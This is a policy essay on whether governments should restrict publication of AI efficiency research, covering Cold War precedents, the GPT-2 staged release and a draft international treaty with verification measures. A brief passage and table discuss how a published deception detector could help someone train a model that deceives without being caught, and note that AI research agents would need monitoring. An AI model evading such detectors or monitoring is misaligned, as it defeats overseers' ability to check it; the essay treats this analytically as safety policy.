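*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a US National Academies panel, examined whether open science was helping the Soviet military. The panel reported a serious leak of American technology but no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade had done more damage. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through faster research instead of hiding results.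 Its best example was the transistor, which Americans shared information about freely in the early 1950s. The panel credited this openness with much of the country's lead in electronics and computers.

The panel wanted strict control of a few narrow areas and none elsewhere. It recommended restricting university research only if the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
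2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the government could bar nationals of certain countries from the project and take 60 days to comment on a manuscript. The university would keep the right to publish.

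AI training methods clearly meet the first criterion and arguably the second, because a training recipe is a production technique. It is hard to show that a method meets the third if it makes every kind of model slightly cheaper. Many methods fail the fourth, since Chinese developers discover and publish their own. But the panel also gave supporters of restriction an argument, because it worried much more about practical know-how than about published science. It thought a foreign visitor who spent months on a research team could learn far more than someone who only read the team's papers.

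The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), issued under President Reagan, made it official policy to favor openness. The directive lets the government restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

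The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008, after universities complained of new limits following the September 11 attacks, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. It did so again in 2010 and, according to the university association COGR (2025), in August 2025. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, also found the principles still valid.

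The directive doesn't cover companies' proprietary research, which includes most frontier AI work, and Congress can override it. The defense acts for 2025 and 2026 limit Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, according to the AAU, another university association. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the policy as still current but under pressure. A ban on publishing efficiency methods would go much further than the pressure so far, which has mostly concerned whom researchers work with, because it would restrict what they may say.

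### Whom a publication helps

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing a finding makes misuse more or less likely. Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps them most when they can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

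Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, a good defense exists and people can adopt it cheaply. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

Applied to three kinds of finding, the framework gives different answers.

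| | Software flaw | Cheaper training method | Method for detecting deception in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often | Rival states could, but small groups rarely | Strong developers probably could |
| What could attackers do with it? | Break into systems that lack the fix | Train better models, if they have chips | Train a model to evade the detector |
| What could defenders do with it? | Fix the flaw | Train their own models more cheaply | Test their models and improve the detector |
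| When is it best to publish? | Once a fix is ready | No clear date | Usually at once, keeping some test cases private |

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Publishing a flaw after a short delay therefore works well as long as programmers can keep up, which has become harder. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spends hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

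A cheaper training method has no such fix. Publishing one probably harms security somewhat if it makes a dangerous capability much cheaper, and hardly at all if it saves 10%. The groups that would benefit most from such a method include some hostile ones, but also most universities and startups, so secrecy keeps it from all of them.

A published deception detector could help somebody train a model to deceive without being caught. Researchers at the University of Washington saw a similar effect with Grover, a model they built to write fake news. When they used a detector to filter out the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. But if developers kept their detectors secret, each would have to trust its own without outside testing. Publishing the method while keeping some test cases private gives defenders most of the benefit.

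Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that much AI misuse exploits social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of science, so it cannot settle the fifth premise on its own. Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ask what rule they would want for the whole field, and to disregard the argument that someone else will publish anyway. That makes sense for scientists agreeing on norms, but a government acting alone can't set the rule for foreign researchers, so it has to take their publications into account.

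### What GPT-2 taught

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released the weights in stages. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, and larger ones followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

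OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2 at the start, so the case is a better test of withholding weights than of withholding methods. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version before the final release to show that an attacker could do the same. But Hugging Face and the team behind Grover held back under policies similar to OpenAI's, and as of August nobody had publicly released a full-size model of that design.

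OpenAI used the delay for research with four outside institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

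Detecting synthetic text turned out to be harder than it looked. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported a detector that was about 95% accurate but not good enough to use by itself. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 texts are synthetic and the detector classifies 95% of both synthetic and human texts correctly. It catches 95 synthetic texts but also flags 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the texts it flags are synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought necessary, about 91% of flagged texts would be synthetic.

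By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay worked, that the model was too weak to do much harm or that the company failed to detect misuse. The case shows that a developer can gain a few months for useful research, but not that those months prevented harm.

Staged releases also depend on keeping model weights secure. Stability AI planned a staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company began offering hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

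Most developers later chose to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. Anthropic returned to withholding in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that about two months later Anthropic sold access to anyone who could pay, and he takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But Anthropic had said from the beginning that it planned a wider release once it had better safeguards, and defenders had used the model in the meantime to find flaws. Mythos was a better candidate for delay than GPT-2, because programmers can fix software much more easily than readers can learn to spot synthetic text.

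### Slower progress

Researchers build on each other's work, find each other's mistakes and borrow methods from other fields. JASON expects formal controls to weaken all of this and to raise the cost of research, but it was writing about science in general and did not estimate the size of these effects. AI offers at least one clear example of the benefits of openness, since *DAPO* improved on R1's published training method within two months.

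Supporters of restriction can propose a delay instead of a ban, such as the 60-day review from 1982. The National Academies panel wanted scientists to send a manuscript to the government and the journal at the same time, so the review would often have added little to the usual wait for publication. AI researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them. If a review had delayed both R1 and *DAPO* by 60 days, the improved method would have become public almost six months after R1 was ready, instead of less than two. Each further improvement would add another 60 days.

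A second reply is that the rule could be narrow. JASON advises against lists of sensitive fields, because a list detailed enough to be useful would be too hard to maintain. It would instead have each project judged when researchers apply for a grant, by asking whether releasing the results would have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security. Few general efficiency methods would meet that test. The review also wouldn't cover companies that fund their own research, since they don't apply for grants.

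Voluntary restraint would do less harm to science, safety research and public oversight than a law would. The analyst Dallas Boyd has proposed that scientists and journalists publicly disapprove of reckless disclosures, but FAS's *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* points out that the people most likely to listen are probably careful already.

### Fewer chances for poorer institutions

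Efficiency lets developers with little money take part in AI research. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20, according to Willison (2024). A student could repeat many times an experiment that only well-funded groups could afford five years earlier. Openly released models also help people whose languages have too little text to train a model from scratch. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that developers can adapt multilingual models to such languages.

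Suppose that a university can spend $50,000 on a training run and wants to study a kind of model that now costs $450,000 to train. If published methods become three times as efficient every year, it can afford the run in two years. If secrecy cuts the public rate to twofold, it has to wait about 3.2 years:

log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.2

If the leading companies privately kept tripling the efficiency of their methods each year, those methods would by then be about 3.6 times as efficient as the public ones.

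A government could share restricted methods with approved universities, but approval requires secure computers, staff to manage them and limits on who may enter the laboratory. JASON warns that only some institutions could afford this, and some universities have already said they will not accept research funding with such conditions. Open weights are a better partial solution, provided the government does not restrict them too, because a university can study a finished model without knowing how to train it cheaply.

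### Harm to safety research

Many methods make models both safer and more useful, so a rule against spreading capability can also stop safety techniques from spreading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful and also became a standard way to make them refuse dangerous requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers might have released less safe models for longer.

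Outside safety researchers also need access to model weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model sees its answers but not the internal activity that produced them, and can't retrain it to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. GPT-2's partners had the model's weights, so they could alter it and test detectors on the altered versions.

Supporters of restriction can reply that most of this work can use older open-weight models, and that vetted researchers could study the newest ones under supervision. Older models are useful but limited, because a deception detector that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one that hides deception better. Supervised access depends heavily on who does the vetting. If a company chooses its own auditors, they may fear losing access after an unflattering report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral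 board to choose who gets early access. That would reduce the pressure on auditors, but the board would still approve only some people, and useful findings often come from researchers nobody thought to invite.

### Exclusion of foreign researchers

Over 20% of the US workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics is foreign born, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). Formal controls can bar foreigners whatever country they come from. JASON worries that this would discourage students who would otherwise study in the United States and stay.

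The main argument for exclusion is that people transfer know-how better than papers do. COGR summarizes a congressional report that counted about 1,400 publications with Pentagon funding and Chinese collaborators between June 2023 and June 2025, more than 700 of which involved organizations tied to China's defense research. COGR mentions doubts about the data's accuracy, but even a much smaller number would justify checking some partnerships.

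Two aims of American policy are now in tension. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that the administration wants automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, while also attracting "top-tier global talent". In the same month, August 2026, the Department of War said it had told 30 institutions to review their foreign ties, and that they had to end problematic partnerships to remain eligible for federal research money.

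The 1982 panel's approach of keeping nationals of certain countries off particular projects does less damage than a general clearance requirement. It would still do considerable damage in AI, where many leading researchers are Chinese. Most of those who go to American institutions stay, so excluding them could send a rival some of the skills the policy is meant to protect.

### Concentrated power and weaker scrutiny

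Secrecy leaves the best methods with a few companies and the officials who oversee them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier, 2026) describes the early users of Mythos as mostly large technology and security firms. These firms could look for flaws in their own products before most other companies had the tool.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, has grown more cautious about giving governments power to deal with uncertain risks. "Policy is a ratchet," Clark wrote in a passage quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, because governments rarely give up powers they have gained. Anthropic would be subject to such powers, which is a reason to read the warning with some care, but the born-secret rule of 1946 is an example of a government power that is still in force.

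Supporters can point out that the cost of chips already concentrates AI development in a few companies, and that the policy is meant to keep dangerous methods in fewer hands. An expiry date on the restrictions would help, as would the 1982 panel's proposal that the government regularly count them. But the companies that hold the secrets would still have a commercial advantage and an interest in having the restrictions renewed.

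Openness also helps outsiders hold companies to account, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. OpenAI published its loss record, which let METR calculate that the company's pretraining had sped up. CAISI could test DeepSeek's V4 Pro without relying on the company's own figures, and found it further behind the frontier than those figures suggested.

Companies could instead report their methods to the government in confidence. Officials would then know more than they do now, since companies already keep many of their best methods secret. But the public would have to trust those officials' conclusions and may learn little itself, as with the framework for reviewing new models, which is unpublished.

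Secrecy about efficiency would also make chip controls harder to design. To set a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and independent estimates of how fast that amount is falling come largely from published papers and open models. If the best methods were secret, outside researchers would underestimate what a given number of chips can do, and nobody outside the government could tell whether a threshold was too high.

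For general efficiency methods, these losses appear to outweigh the benefit, a national lead of about two months in the earlier illustration. The fifth premise is much more plausible for a detailed method of causing serious harm when few people need the method for other work, especially if a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.

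## Banning efficiency research by international agreement

If one government restricted AI research on its own, it could lose the lead to developers elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Barnett works, has therefore drafted an international ban. The ban is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which could take decades.

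The draft exists in two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues revised it into an agreement led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

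### Why a limit on compute needs a limit on research

Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations are subject to international review. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10^22 operations, so they would need almost two years to do 10^24. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally good model in about 11 weeks. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years:

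log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would take about 14 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about new kinds of AI that need far less compute than current ones, and about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone saved about two years of ordinary progress.

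The research ban is meant to keep the compute limit working. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the plan still relies mainly on hardware, so its controls on know-how protect chip controls rather than replace them.

### What the draft would ban

*Article VIII* of the original draft lists five kinds of Restricted Research:

1. Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they make models more capable or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use.
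2. Methods for training across many sites or on consumer hardware.
3. Research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in making AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty defines "methods used to create frontier models" very broadly, to include architectures, training algorithms, data curation and ways of dividing work among chips, but not techniques such as prompting that leave a model's parameters unchanged. It would have covered GRPO when GRPO was new, but apparently not speculative decoding. The treaty also covers chip research, partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

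The revised version is narrower. It covers training methods that would "significantly increase" general capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to get there, and it exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. It no longer lists other kinds of AI separately but still restricts work on them that would advance toward superintelligence.

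An international Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and let the division review it. States would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The ban goes further than the Atomic Energy Act, which both versions cite as a precedent, because that act keeps weapons research secret but lets the government continue it.

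In the original draft, a council of 15 states has the final say. It consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need a majority. In the revised version, the United States and China decide, at least at first, and each has a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but only for 30 days. Either government could therefore end an emergency ban on a new method by refusing to extend it.

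The revised version also adds a list of approved techniques, the only ones allowed in training runs above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve these runs in writing. Unlike a list of forbidden methods, a list of approved ones would not reveal any secrets.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make this plan unworkable by the time governments want it. The paper rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new and more efficient kinds of AI, training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can run without human help.

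Barnett rates a failure of the research limits themselves as only difficult to reverse. Governments could restore a broken ban, but they could not undo the discovery of new methods in the meantime.

Barnett expects that a halt without research limits would probably last only a few months, but its length depends on how fast methods improve. Over six months, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the lowest rate of improvement the paper cites and 7.7 at the highest. A compute limit set with some margin could remain effective much more easily at the lowest rate than at the highest.

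Even so, none of Barnett's recommendations for today restricts research. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chip use, following what AI systems can do, and starting talks with China. Barnett chose measures that impose relatively little burden now and keep a later halt possible. But if algorithmic progress is as hard to reverse as the paper suggests, each year of waiting will make that halt harder to enforce.

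### Checking that researchers have stopped

Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot see whether somebody is working on a better training method. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 measures that could help, from search warrants to sting operations. Many of them depend on how few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues give these rough figures:

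| Group | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|
| Those critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The estimate of 5,000 people is extrapolated from 2,708 contributors named in six companies' papers and announcements. Interviewing them twice a year would mean about 40 interviews every working day, which is manageable. Interviewing everyone who attends the top conferences would mean about 560 a day. Interviewing the smaller group may be enough to detect a frontier project, but useful ideas can also come from people outside that group.

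Under the revised agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or work in neighboring fields, while the person's own government watches for misconduct. Inspectors could also track where these people work and place full-time auditors in some organizations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that interviewees may reveal a violation unintentionally, unlike informants, who choose to report one. Lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

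The agreement gives informants confidential reporting channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and safe travel documents. It also voids any confidentiality contract that would stop them from reporting a violation. Scher also suggests strong incentives, citing an American program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 for reports of securities fraud. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both interviews and informant programs as highly feasible within a year.

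Informants are a much greater threat to large projects than to small ones. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 20 people would have an 82% chance of getting through the year unreported. With 500 people, the chance would be under 1%.

Inspectors could also check whether developers are using new methods. A secret group might discover a method on a small hidden cluster, but it would need far more chips to train a large model with it. If nearly all large clusters are monitored, inspectors can review the training code there and look for techniques that nobody knew before the ban. AI could do most of the review, so that fewer people would see a company's code.

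These checks don't have to catch everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would rise by 1% to 12% a year instead of tripling. The compute needed for a given capability would then take at least 21 years to fall tenfold, compared with about two years now. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and AI systems could do more of the work.

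### Where verification could fail

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat, for about two decades. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, the program employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In a closed state, then, any one person's chance of informing can be far below 1% a year. But the treaty had no verification system, so Biopreparat is better evidence against relying on a signed promise than against inspections.

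An AI program could be much smaller. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalog required less computing capacity than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A state could use a small one to collect new methods during the ban, give the required 12 months' notice, and apply the methods on its large clusters after leaving the agreement.

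The revised rules on surprise inspections make cheating easier. The original draft required a majority of the 15 council members to approve an inspection. The revision requires unanimity, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access, which is too little time to move a large cluster unnoticed but more than enough to delete code. A veto would at least make the other government suspicious, and both governments could still use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations.

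Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Barnett warns that this would undermine tracking, and losing even a few dozen people could matter if only hundreds are critical. The original treaty's *Article IX* would have inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts and employment, while the revised version mentions only employment. A country that took researchers in would still need chips, which members would refuse to sell it. Members could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists to keep them from selling their skills.

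AI systems that do research pose a bigger problem, because tracking people does not reveal what the systems are doing. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people use models. Scher suggests keeping new models from learning to do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data.

That suggestion would have worked better a few years ago. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, and their agreement lets people keep using those models. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading developers' code, and people could download capable coding models. An agreement signed now would have to monitor how people use those models or accept that some restricted research will continue. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and ethical objections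 than monitoring people.

### The critics and the authors' answers

One objection is that the ban would cover much of ordinary computer science. A drug discovery project, for example, may produce a better way to adjust a model's parameters during training that works just as well for chatbots. It is unclear whether the exemption for specific applications would then apply. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the ban narrow, with negligible harm outside AI, but concede that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. In their notes, they write that it would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. In the article, they limit it to "dramatic" savings, which would let many small improvements add up to a large one.

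*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a lawyer's critique of similar proposals, argues that a ban must name concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties did, rather than the outcome it is meant to prevent. The treaty's compute limits do this, but its article on research mostly does not, because officials would have to judge whether a method leads toward superintelligence. Scher's study of verification does not settle where to draw that line, which is the hardest part of the definition.

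Another objection is that a ban would intrude on scientific life. Researchers could face monitoring software on their work computers, review of their papers before publication, and prison for pursuing a prohibited idea. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that limits on compute will fail without it. They add that the current path is more dangerous to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone who doubts it would be accepting certain intrusions to prevent an unlikely concentration of power.

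Many critics are unconvinced by the extinction argument behind the treaty. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book behind the treaty and finds its case unproven. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another critical review, describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within AI safety. Scher and colleagues answer that governments need not be certain, because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other field. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at every task. Such surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but not that it is correct. Even a 10% risk would justify this ban only if the ban worked and less drastic measures did not.

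LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a narrower bargain that would leave most efficiency research unrestricted. China would ban recursive self-improvement, and the United States would let China buy chips on equal terms, as part of an agreement to jointly manage the pace of frontier AI development. This is closer to a trade of chip controls for research controls than MIRI's plan is. The bargain would be risky for the United States because China could keep the chips if it broke its promise, and its larger data centers would make automated research easier to hide.
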